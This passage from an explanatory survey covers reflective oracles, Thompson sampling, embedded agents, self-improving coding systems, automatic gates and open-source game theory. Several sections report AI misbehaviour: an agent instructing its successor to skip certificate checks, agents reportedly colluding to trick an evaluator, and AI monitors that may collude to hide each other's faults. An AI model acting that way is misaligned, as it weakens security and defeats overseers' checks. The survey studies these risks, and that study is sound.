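Since a reflective oracle exists, proposals close to its answers pass at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many proposals, so the program can return to any stage only finitely often. After that, it only refines its answers, which approach those of a reflective oracle.

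Such an oracle is called limit computable, meaning that a program's successive estimates get as close as one likes to its answers, but the program never outputs how close they are. This is consistent with the proof that no program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers to within 1/3, because that proof applies to programs that stop and give an answer. The search is also infeasible in practice, since stage 10 covers only ten queries and ten steps of each program but has more than 10^30 possible proposals.

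### When the players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of the game. If players must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that they reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The mismatcher wins one third but could win two thirds by always playing tails.

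Each agent keeps to its routine because it began with a strong belief that any departure would bring a reward of zero forever after. Both also give the true game a positive probability, but they could only get evidence against the zero-reward belief by departing from their routines, so they never reach equilibrium.

An agent therefore has to explore. Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, does this by acting on hypotheses drawn at random:

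1. The agent draws one possible environment, with the probabilities given by its current beliefs.
2. It acts as though this environment were the real one, for long enough that the rewards after that stretch count for little.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it has seen and draws again.

If each round counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, and the agent is willing to neglect a hundredth of the total weight, a stretch lasts 44 rounds. The agent neglects less of the weight over time, so its stretches get longer. Occasionally it draws an environment in which departing from its routine is worthwhile, so it departs and learns what happens.

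Leike and colleagues proved that if all the players in a game with computable rules are Thompson samplers over their class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. The players do not need to know the game. With the right oracle, their strategies are limit computable.

The players may not reach a desirable equilibrium. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma need not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. They also learn only about situations they reach. Players who know one another's strategies from the start can plan optimally even for situations that never arise, but learners generally cannot.

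The theorem also doesn't limit the harm an agent can do while exploring. It compares how well the agent can expect to do from now on with the best it could still do, whatever it has done before. An insulin pump controller that used Thompson sampling might sample an environment in which an enormous dose is harmless, give that dose, and kill the patient. No later action could help, so the controller would then count as acting optimally. The fearful agents in matching pennies avoid this danger because they never test whether it is real.

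### Bayesian players and an agent that predicts itself

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem in 2025. They say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own question, which was about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. To answer it, they needed a class containing a strategy that gives positive weight to every other strategy in the class. A player could then use that strategy as its forecast of an unknown opponent.

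The obvious choice is a weighted average of all the strategies, but a forecast of the next move requires a division:

(probability of the history and the next move) / (probability of the history so far)

With priors of Solomonoff's kind, a program with the oracle can only approach each of these probabilities from below. Their ratio may go up or down as both estimates rise, so the program cannot sample from it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore wrote a program that has a copy of its own code and replaces the denominator with the probability that its own forecasts, as completed by the oracle, gave to the history so far. The program can get this probability from the oracle to any accuracy, so only the numerator has to be approached from below. The resulting strategy belongs to the class and gives weight to everything in it.

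Players who forecast one another in this way satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so they come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, if they care almost only about the present round, they end up playing heads about half the time. When both moves look equally good, players in the class query the oracle, which answers at random. Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomise, since a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply, but that reply may lie outside the class.

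This supports using Nash equilibrium for players who have had long enough to learn, but not for players who have just met. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock, paper, scissors player who has seen an opponent choose rock most of the time. A Bayesian would naturally choose paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy gives all three moves equal odds.

The 2025 paper also extends the result on Thompson sampling and gives more complete proofs. The players are in a single endless game that need not repeat, and they may start without knowing that other players exist. Each player can have more than two actions, and the available actions can differ between players. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle that keeps track of which kind of output each query concerns. A separate oracle for each player would not be enough, because the oracles would have to answer consistently about one another.

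They also applied their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Catt and colleagues proposed it in 2023. AIXI chooses an action by considering every sequence of actions it might take afterwards. Self-AIXI instead estimates how much reward to expect if it takes an action now and then behaves as it predicts it will. It bases this estimate on one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. A chess player using this method who often loses endgames would avoid exchanging queens even where a perfect player should exchange them.

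Self-AIXI always takes the action that looks best, which improves on its own predicted behaviour by one step. It then learns from its record that it makes such improvements, and comes to expect more of them. Some machine learning systems do something similar when they search a tree of possible moves and train a network to predict the result, so that the next search can be narrower.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Their argument holds only if the agent's own policy is among those it considers, and they did not construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the policies programs can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class, so Self-AIXI has consistent beliefs about itself. The argument also requires the agent to behave reasonably in situations it never reaches. Nobody has shown this for any class, so Self-AIXI's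 convergence to optimal behaviour remains unproved. Unlike the agents in the tiling theorems, Self-AIXI does not have to trust its later choices, because it can predict bad ones and allow for them.

### Learning part of a pattern

An opponent may follow a clear rule in some situations and be unpredictable in others. Kusum studied the corresponding problem for prediction, without agents or games. If every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it and the remaining digits can be anything, a good predictor should learn to expect the repeats, even though it can't foresee the other digits.

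Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff prediction can fail at this. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free digits so that it never consistently assigns high probability to the repeats. A normalised version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn them.

Kusum proved that the reflective version learns such rules too. The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule for the repeated digits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the others. A program with a reflective oracle can look up those forecasts, so this hypothesis is one of the predictor's hypotheses and has positive weight. The probability it assigns to the observed digits can therefore exceed the predictor's only by a bounded factor. Since the two forecasts differ only on the repeated digits, the predictor must eventually become nearly certain of those.

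The theorem also covers rules that only set limits, such as "the next digit is a 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8". If such a rule takes B bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, then the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than ε is at most

B · ln 2 / (2ε²)

For a rule of 100 bits and misses of more than 0.1, this is about 3,500 forecasts, however long the sequence continues. The same method shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts of around 70 per cent, the event happens around 70 per cent of those times, provided we give less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range.

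Kusum's last theorem shows that there is an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. The construction stores the hypotheses in the forecasts for histories that consist of a run of 1s followed by a 0. If a hypothesis gives some digit a probability of 0.6, the predictor's forecast at the assigned history is 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.533. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the 0.6. Any actual sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the encoding affects at most one forecast along that sequence. Kusum left open whether the standard reflective predictor's forecasts are already enough to compute every hypothesis.

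### Agents inside the world they predict

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google, is the paper in this line of work that comes closest to machine learning. It addresses a practical problem with most reinforcement learning, which improves an agent's policy using past results. When several agents learn at once, those results soon go out of date because the other agents have changed. Some algorithms allow for this by estimating how an agent's actions will influence what the others learn, but they often assume that the others aren't doing the same.

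Meulemans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of Bayesian agent. A decoupled agent has beliefs about its environment, which may contain other agents, but treats its own policy as separate from that environment. AIXI and the reflective players described above are decoupled. So is Self-AIXI, because its beliefs about itself are not connected to its beliefs about the world. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself. It uses a single model to predict both its actions and its observations, so its own actions can be evidence about what other agents will do.

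In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose an agent expects the other player to match its choice with probability p, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is more than 5/7. Two copies of one program can therefore cooperate, whereas the causal agents built on reflective oracles defect against their own copies.

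This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which some philosophers reject because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also think it suits current models, which estimate the probability of one thing given another and cannot easily represent an intervention.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior leads an agent to expect others to resemble it. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies of the same program take little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives vastly more weight to a universe with two copies. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That information may not be enough for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5,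 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates only if it assigns a probability above 5/7 to the other agent making the same choice.

The result on learning uses a new kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come close to such an equilibrium. They may still have wrong beliefs about actions they never take, because they never test those beliefs. They reach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them only under further conditions.

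To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper extends the reflective oracle framework and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The designer has to build a predictor out of an oracle's answers about single probabilities, whereas the inductor is itself a predictor that programs can consult. It has to forecast what happens in a universe that may contain agents using its forecasts, including what those agents do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists.

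Ordinary Solomonoff prediction cannot replace a reflective universal inductor. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that uses Solomonoff prediction to predict actions and observations together. The agent's hypotheses do not include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn certain sequences. No ordinary program can be a reflective universal inductor, because the inductor's hypotheses include all computable universes, and no program can learn to predict them all.

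Meulemans and colleagues connect this theory with foundation models, large networks that developers first train to predict text and other data. They call embedded Bayesian agents a "theoretical model organism" for foundation models that act as agents. Such a model's record alternates between actions and observations, and the model can predict both. Developers now mostly use the predictive model as the starting point for a policy, which they improve by reinforcement learning on past results. Meulemans and colleagues propose instead that the agent keep using its predictions to choose its actions.

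No experiment in the paper supports the comparison: its contents list definitions, proofs and discussion. The argument is that the theoretical agents and the trained models have the same form, since both predict actions and observations jointly. It does not follow that a trained model's forecasts about copies of itself are accurate, or that the model would cooperate with them if it acted on those forecasts. To build a working version, developers would have to approximate at least four parts of the theory:

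- A trained network would replace the mixture over all universes. The theorems need the true universe to have positive weight, and nobody knows how to check whether a network in effect considers a world that contains copies of itself.
- The network would have to predict agents that use the same network. Developers could train it on games between its own copies, but every round of training would change the players and make the old records less accurate. Repeated revision of this kind may go round in circles, as it does in the search for an oracle's answer about the program that does the opposite.
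- The model would have to give every possible action some positive probability, since otherwise its forecasts after an unexpected action are undefined. Language models usually do this, but a forecast about an action that the model almost never takes would rest on very little data.
- The agent could not plan over an unlimited future. The paper defines versions that look only a few steps ahead and learn a policy.

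Researchers could start with a test much smaller than a full system, in which a model plays the prisoner's dilemma against exact copies of itself and against models with different training. They could measure how much the model's forecast of the other player's move depends on its own move. If it forecasts the same move from its opponent whether it cooperates or defects, choosing by those forecasts will lead it to defect even against an exact copy.

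## Do builders of self-improving AI systems use this work?

A system that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, like the proof-based agents of the tiling papers, requires a proof for each rewrite. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, note that the Gödel machine may rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs, as long as it proves from its current axioms that the change is beneficial by its current measure of utility.

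Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the Löbian obstacle stops the Gödel machine from proving that a rewrite would do strictly better than leaving its code alone. Schmidhuber had already described a more general limit. In a passage that *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes, he wrote that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove.

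Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that such a machine must miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program beats an old one, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0, which may be true only because the old one runs forever. A computer can work through all possible proofs and list every pair of programs for which a fixed set of axioms proves an improvement. No computer can list every pair that really is an improvement, because it could then recognise every program that scores 0, which is impossible. So the first list must leave out infinitely many real improvements, because if it left out only a finite number, a programmer could complete it by hand.

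### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which a group including Jeff Clune presented in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the proofs. Its designers considered the original impractical and tested each change on coding benchmarks instead. The machine rewrites the code that surrounds a language model and makes it an agent that can repair software. In each round, a version of the agent from an archive edits its own code, and the machine tests the result. Later rounds can start from any version in the archive.

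According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine's reported score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. The reported score of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another system from 2025 that edits its own code, rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Both systems more than doubled their reported scores without proving anything about their successors, though the figures do not show which method is better because the systems attempted different selections of tasks.

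Other systems use different tests. The Self-Taught Optimizer applies a program for improving code to its own code and judges the result by benchmark scores. AIDE², a research agent, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by running and scoring candidate programs. Another method from 2026 judges each version partly by how well its descendants have done, and uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to develop next. Leike and colleagues' players also used Thompson sampling, but the technique is much older than their work, so its use here isn't evidence that they influenced this method.

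*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed many of these systems and concluded that their builders had given up the Gödel machine's guarantees for statistical checks. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise reports that where builders have no proofs, they run the code and use the results.

A test covers only the cases someone included. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of a program that should return the item at a given position in a three-item list, numbered 0 to 2, or a default value if the position is outside the list. One attempted repair checks that the position is not too high but does not check for negative numbers. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. Testing all eight positions the task allows,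 from −3 to 4, reveals the mistake, but a successor acting in the world will meet far more situations than anyone can list.

An undetected fault can also pass from one version to the next. In a 2026 system called Hyperagents, one agent modifies another and can also change how it does this. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to its benchmark involving websites with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. Pu and colleagues report that the first agent responded by giving the second a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

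Agents may also try to influence the test itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points to reports on that year's incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to these reports, agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. A laboratory that uses tests to decide whether it can trust a model therefore has to ask whether the test changed the model's behavior.

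### Can a gate accept every improvement and nothing else?

Several theory papers of 2026 ask what an automatic test can guarantee. Moser and colleagues call such a test a gate. It is a program that examines an old agent and a proposed new one, and always stops with an answer, accept or reject. Ideally, a gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else, but no gate can do this for all programs. Take an old agent that scores 0. For any gate, we can write a new agent q that does the following:

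1. q obtains a copy of its own code.
2. q runs the gate on the old agent and this copy.
3. q prints 0 if the gate accepts the copy, and 1 if the gate rejects it.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement. The program D made the perfect predictor P fail in the same way.

The gate also fails if we require only that it pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Suppose the list contains a single new agent, followed by endless copies of the old one. If the new agent prints 0 when the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, the gate is wrong either way.

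Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer at least two times in three. A slower program could try every possible sequence of flips and give the more probable answer. This program would be a perfect gate without flipping coins, which is impossible.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but some agent that defeats the gate still exists, and each decision to accept or reject gives a proposer information about the gate. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, since such a gate is not just a program.

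Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by having the gate consider only a fixed number of proposals and count only what each agent prints within T steps. The gate can then run every proposal and pick one with a higher score, if there is one. The agent q can no longer defeat the gate, because q has to run the gate to decide what to print, and the gate takes longer than T steps.

But the gate now has to run each successor to test whether it is better. A1 could have tested its child this way in the problem of the two registers, though only by doing all the child's work. The test also measures only how the successor performs on the tasks it was given, within the time limit.

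Because of the time limit, a gate can approve a steady decline. Suppose there are six tasks, and the gate counts only correct answers that arrive in time:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the score it checks, but the final version fails half of the tasks. This happens even though none of the versions is trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline. The problem is not purely theoretical, as Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Song and others which found that acceptance scores can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls.

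In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues cite Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and Soares and Fallenstein, as earlier research. They describe their contribution as translating the difficulties raised in such work into machine learning terms, but they use no result from the tiling papers. Their proofs rely on Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain and use a copy of its own code.

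Their model also leaves out the central difficulty of tiling. The gate is separate from the agent and stays the same in every round, so no version has to approve a successor that will judge later changes by its own standards. This does happen in some working systems. Zhang and colleagues mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. Lu describes a study by Guo and others in which agents edit their own tests, and an external audit that the agents do not write compares each proposed version with the current one.

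### How much testing is enough?

Lu distinguishes two ways a system can improve. It may get better at finding answers that its checking procedure would accept, or the procedure may change to accept answers to more problems. A higher score does not show which has happened. Lu also proves that if every version has to work under the same sound checking procedure and the same limits on time and length, rewriting the agent cannot take it beyond the class of problems that such a procedure can handle. The agent may still become much better at finding answers.

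Repeating a test helps only if the builder combines the results properly. Suppose a checker passes a bad version a quarter of the time. If the builder runs the checker three times independently and follows the majority, the bad version is accepted about 16 per cent of the time. If the builder accepts any version that passes at least one of the three runs, the bad version is accepted about 58 per cent of the time.

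For the choice between an old version and a new one, Lu gives a statistical rule. Both versions attempt the same m tasks, which nobody has used before. Let Y be the new version's average advantage, on a scale from −1 to 1. The builder accepts the new version only if

Y > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

Here τ is the improvement that the builder requires, and b allows for tests that favour the new version more than real use would. The probability of wrongly accepting the new version is then at most δ. Suppose τ and b are 0, δ is 5 per cent, and each of 16 tasks has a clear winner. The new version must win at least 13, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good.

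These small risks add up over a long series of updates, as the small doubts did in the probabilistic tiling work of 2018. One solution is to allow half of the risk limit for the first comparison, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. The total risk then stays within the limit even if the series never ends.

The number of tasks per comparison has to grow, but only slowly. If the total risk is 5 per cent and each new version has an average advantage of 0.5, Lu's formula requires about 30 tasks for the first comparison and about 580 for the hundredth. In this sense, a statistical test can be used to approve successors indefinitely, whereas the countdown of theories has to stop.

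This guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. First, the tasks must be new each time. Suppose a secret test consists of one task chosen at random from 100, and a builder has 100 candidates, each of which can do a different one of these tasks and nothing else. Each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of passing, but if the builder gives them all the same test, one is certain to pass.

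Second, b must be large enough. If the new version always does better in tests but the old one always does better in real use, more testing only makes the builder more confident in the wrong choice. The test results cannot show how large b should be, so the builder needs other evidence that the tests resemble real use.

In a companion paper, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when an agent that has learned from a teacher can safely do without one. Suppose the agent has to learn which of the last three binary digits of a number matter. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits that matter are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The teacher gives the answers 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Two rules fit these answers. Either the last two digits matter, or only the third from the end does. For the number 1, which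 is 001 in binary, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0.

If the agent had asked about 1 instead of 6, it would have known the correct answer for every number. It could be sure of this only because it already knew the rule's form. Lu proves that no general method can extract this kind of guarantee from arbitrary programs.

Lu also ran experiments with larger problems of this type, in which agents could have an error rate of at most 2 per cent. In one setting, agents that dismissed the teacher once their predictions stopped changing were still above this limit at that point in 193 of 600 trials, so stable behaviour was poor evidence that an agent had finished learning.

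None of the 35 works in the current reference list of *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* is about tiling agents. Lu's limit on the total risk comes from the standard probability rule that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances.

### Introspection and the 2026 survey

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build others at least as complex as themselves. Building on this idea, Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI systems have a similar threshold. It depends on introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own workings and the changes it plans to make.

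They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that can simulate its own source code. They also argue that such programs are equivalent, in a sense they define, to a Gödel machine and share its guarantee of optimality. If so, the programs presumably also share its limitations, including the one that Fallenstein and Soares identified.

According to their review, current language models fall short of full introspection. For example, a model that repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers usually stops improving them after a few rounds. Models also often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

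The paper mentions the Löbian obstacle as a limit on what a system can verify about itself, but sets exact self-verification aside. More introspection would not remove this obstacle, because A1 can already read every line of its child's code but lacks a proof that their shared theory is sound.

The survey by Pu and colleagues distinguishes three things that an AI system can change. A coding agent might do any of the following:

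- It adds an instruction to run tests before submitting its work. This changes how it performs its task.
- It changes the rule for choosing which examples it learns from. This changes how it learns.
- It changes the procedure by which it revises such rules. This changes how it will improve in future.

Pu and colleagues count a system as recursively self-improving only if it makes the third kind of change and then uses the new procedure. This is the closest the survey's framework comes to the tiling problem, because the system is changing what will shape its successors. But Pu and colleagues ask for experimental evidence, obtained by letting the old and new procedures each produce further updates under comparable conditions and comparing the results. Existing evaluations of revised procedures have focused more on capability gains than on whether safety requirements still hold and people can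 still intervene.

The survey lists Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper among its references, but its definition of self-improvement and its framework use no results about tiling. It makes more direct use of Soares's separate work on corrigibility, citing a 2015 paper he co-wrote when it explains the concept.

### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory is the clearest technical descendant of this work. It studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. In 2014 Bárász, who had taken part in MIRI's November 2012 workshop, published a paper with others on programs that cooperate by proving things about one another. Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

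CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, is a simple program of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but changing one character in either program would make them defect.

DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It does not depend on the exact wording of its opponent's code.

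A DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two DupocBots play each other, each needs such a proof about the other. This seems to require an infinitely long argument, so we might expect both to defect.

Löb's theorem shows why they can cooperate. Let C be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and suppose for now that proofs can be any length. If C has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate. The theory T proves this implication, □C → C, from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

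Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for A1, gives these programs a proof they need. T proves □C → C directly from their code, so by Löb's theorem T also proves C.

A real program must eventually stop searching for a proof, and Löb's theorem gives no limit on the length of the proof of C. Critch proved a version that accounts for proof length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let C(k) mean that two copies of DupocBot with limit k cooperate. Roughly, if T proves □ₖC(k) → C(k) for all large enough k, then T proves C(k) for all large enough k.

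T proves this conclusion as a single general statement, and the length of that proof does not depend on k. Suppose the proof has a million characters. Proving C(k) for a particular k takes only a few more lines that mention k, and if k is ten million, writing it takes eight digits. So if ten million is large enough for the theorem to apply, the whole proof is well within a limit of ten million characters, and both programs will find it. But a program that tried every possible text in order of length could never reach a proof of that size in practice.

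An opponent cannot exploit DupocBot because, if the theory is sound, DupocBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent gets 3 when DupocBot cooperates and at most 1 when DupocBot defects. No program can do better against DupocBot than another DupocBot does, so two DupocBots are in equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system for these programs and checked their results with Lean. They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They used a transposition argument, meaning one that exchanges the roles of the two moves. We can sketch such an argument for two programs with the same limit on proof length:

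1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse. The same exchange turns a proof that CupodBot will cooperate into an equally long proof that DupocBot will defect.
2. Suppose that DupocBot can find a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. DupocBot then cooperates.
3. By line 1, there is also a proof that DupocBot will defect. A sound theory cannot prove this if DupocBot cooperates.
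4. So neither program finds the proof it is looking for. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

AI systems seldom have full access to one another's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, where each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Transparency is full if this distribution always identifies the right program, but if it is the same for every opponent, it gives no information and the programs play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Between these extremes, the distribution might reveal only that the opponent comes from the same company or model family.

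In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where the programs that earned the most became more common. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, because some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate by hiding each other's faults. They suggest that designers pay attention to how much such systems can learn about each other.

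The paper's listed contributions do not include a test of language models, so its experiments give no direct evidence about whether two language models would collude more as they learned more about each other.

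## Why did the work have so little effect on machine learning?

Builders of self-improving AI systems rarely mention the tiling papers, and those who do use none of the theorems. Critics and defenders have offered explanations, several of which could be true at once. The formalism may describe a kind of machine that nobody builds, or one that would need more computing power than any real machine has. Its results may make no testable predictions. The Löbian obstacle may affect only agents that rely on proofs. Or the mathematics may be useful but overlooked, because it came from a small institute with few links to machine learning just as deep learning was coming to dominate the field.

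### Fitting the formalism to a trained network

The LessWrong definition of tiling agents assumes that all the agents share the same axioms. One agent then trusts another if it can prove that whatever the other concludes is true. To apply this definition to a trained network, we have to say what its axioms are and what counts as one of its conclusions.

Take a language model that writes software, and suppose that its developers let it prepare its own next version. It writes the training code, chooses the data and starts the run. We can look in it for each part of the parent agent A1 and its child:

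| Part | In the proof-based agent | In the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G | A sentence that T can reason about | No such sentence. Training rewarded some outputs, but the network does not consult the reward when it acts |
| Rule of action | Act only on a proof that the action achieves G | Billions of multiplications give each possible output a probability, and a random draw picks one |
| Theory T | Fixed axioms, such as those of PA | None. The network can write out correct proofs, but it can also write incorrect ones |
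| Successor's code | A program with a clear rule of action | A list of billions of numbers |
| Default action | A safe action that the designers chose | Keep the present version |

Only the default action is easy to supply. The other gaps stop the argument before it reaches the step that Löb's theorem blocks. A1 read its child's code and proved Do(a) → □(Do(a) → G), but could not remove the □. From a network's code, the parent can prove only a statement like "if the network outputs a, then a certain long calculation assigned a high enough probability to a", which contains neither G nor □.

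A designer could fill some of the gaps by making the network the suggester in a suggester-verifier agent. The suggester can be clever without being trusted, so a language model suits the role well. Lean could check the proofs, and AI systems can already write some of them. But the statement to prove is missing. For a power grid, the verifier would need a formula which implies that the new version will keep hospitals supplied with power. That formula would have to cover how a network with billions of parameters behaves when there are storms, worn switches and human error.

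Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist with links to MIRI, doubted that proof was the right aim. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he discussed how hard it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposed that designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure. A proof about the physical world is only as certain as its premises. If a proof about the grid uses three premises, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, it supports its conclusion with only about 97 per cent confidence, even if a computer has checked every step. Tests might give the same confidence with less work. Fallenstein and Soares had defended proof as a tool for reasoning about source code, where the premises are much more certain. But developers mostly want to know how a new network will affect the world outside the computer.

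MIRI's researchers did not expect advanced AI to look like A1. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) says that practical systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based". Soares used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also argued that logic could still teach us something about systems that use rules of thumb, because if the rules approximate an ideal method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. This argument applies to a network only if the network approximates the kind of reasoner that the formalism describes, and the gaps in the table give reason to doubt that.

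How much a mismatch matters depends on what the research was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different cases for MIRI's theoretical research:

- It produces some knowledge that is useful for safety.
- It makes researchers less confused about agency, without which they have no hope of making advanced AI safe.
- It will lead to a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up.
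- It will lead to a theory precise enough to predict any AI system, however people built it.

Only a theory of the last kind would let machine learning researchers directly analyse the networks they already have. A theory for building a new kind of machine from scratch is of little use to them, because they are already building a different kind. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised a theory of the last kind, although John Wentworth, another safety researcher, was working towards one.

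### Results that need unlimited computation

Many of the results concern machines that nobody could run, but they differ in how far they are from practice:

| Result | What can a program do? |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic of 2013 | It cannot compute the probabilities, even roughly |
| Reflective oracles | It can approach the answers of some oracles, without knowing how close it is |
| Logical induction | It can compute the prices, but far too slowly for practical use |
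| UDT 1.1 | It can compare all the policies only when there are very few observations |
| Cooperation through Löb's theorem | It can find the proof within a fixed limit, though blind search would take too long |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-reference (2015) | It can run in an existing proof checker |

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar programmed a restricted form of self-trust in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs, and applied it to a version of parametric polymorphism. An outside reviewer pointed out that they had not tried it on a self-updating program. They also seemed to have no program inside HOL that could check the proofs it was reasoning about. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview and reported that a follow-up project had run into many practical problems.

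Shannon's ideal chess player influenced programmers even though no machine could run it, and Soares hoped this work would have a similar influence. When a reviewer complained about algorithms that work through all possible proofs, Soares replied that even an impractically slow algorithm was progress, because the existing ideal theories of learning were not computable at all.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, doubted in 2017 that the work would lead to useful approximations. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much less than MIRI hoped for. Soares replied that AIXI had added little because it combined ideas the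 field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better example of basic theory that had helped.

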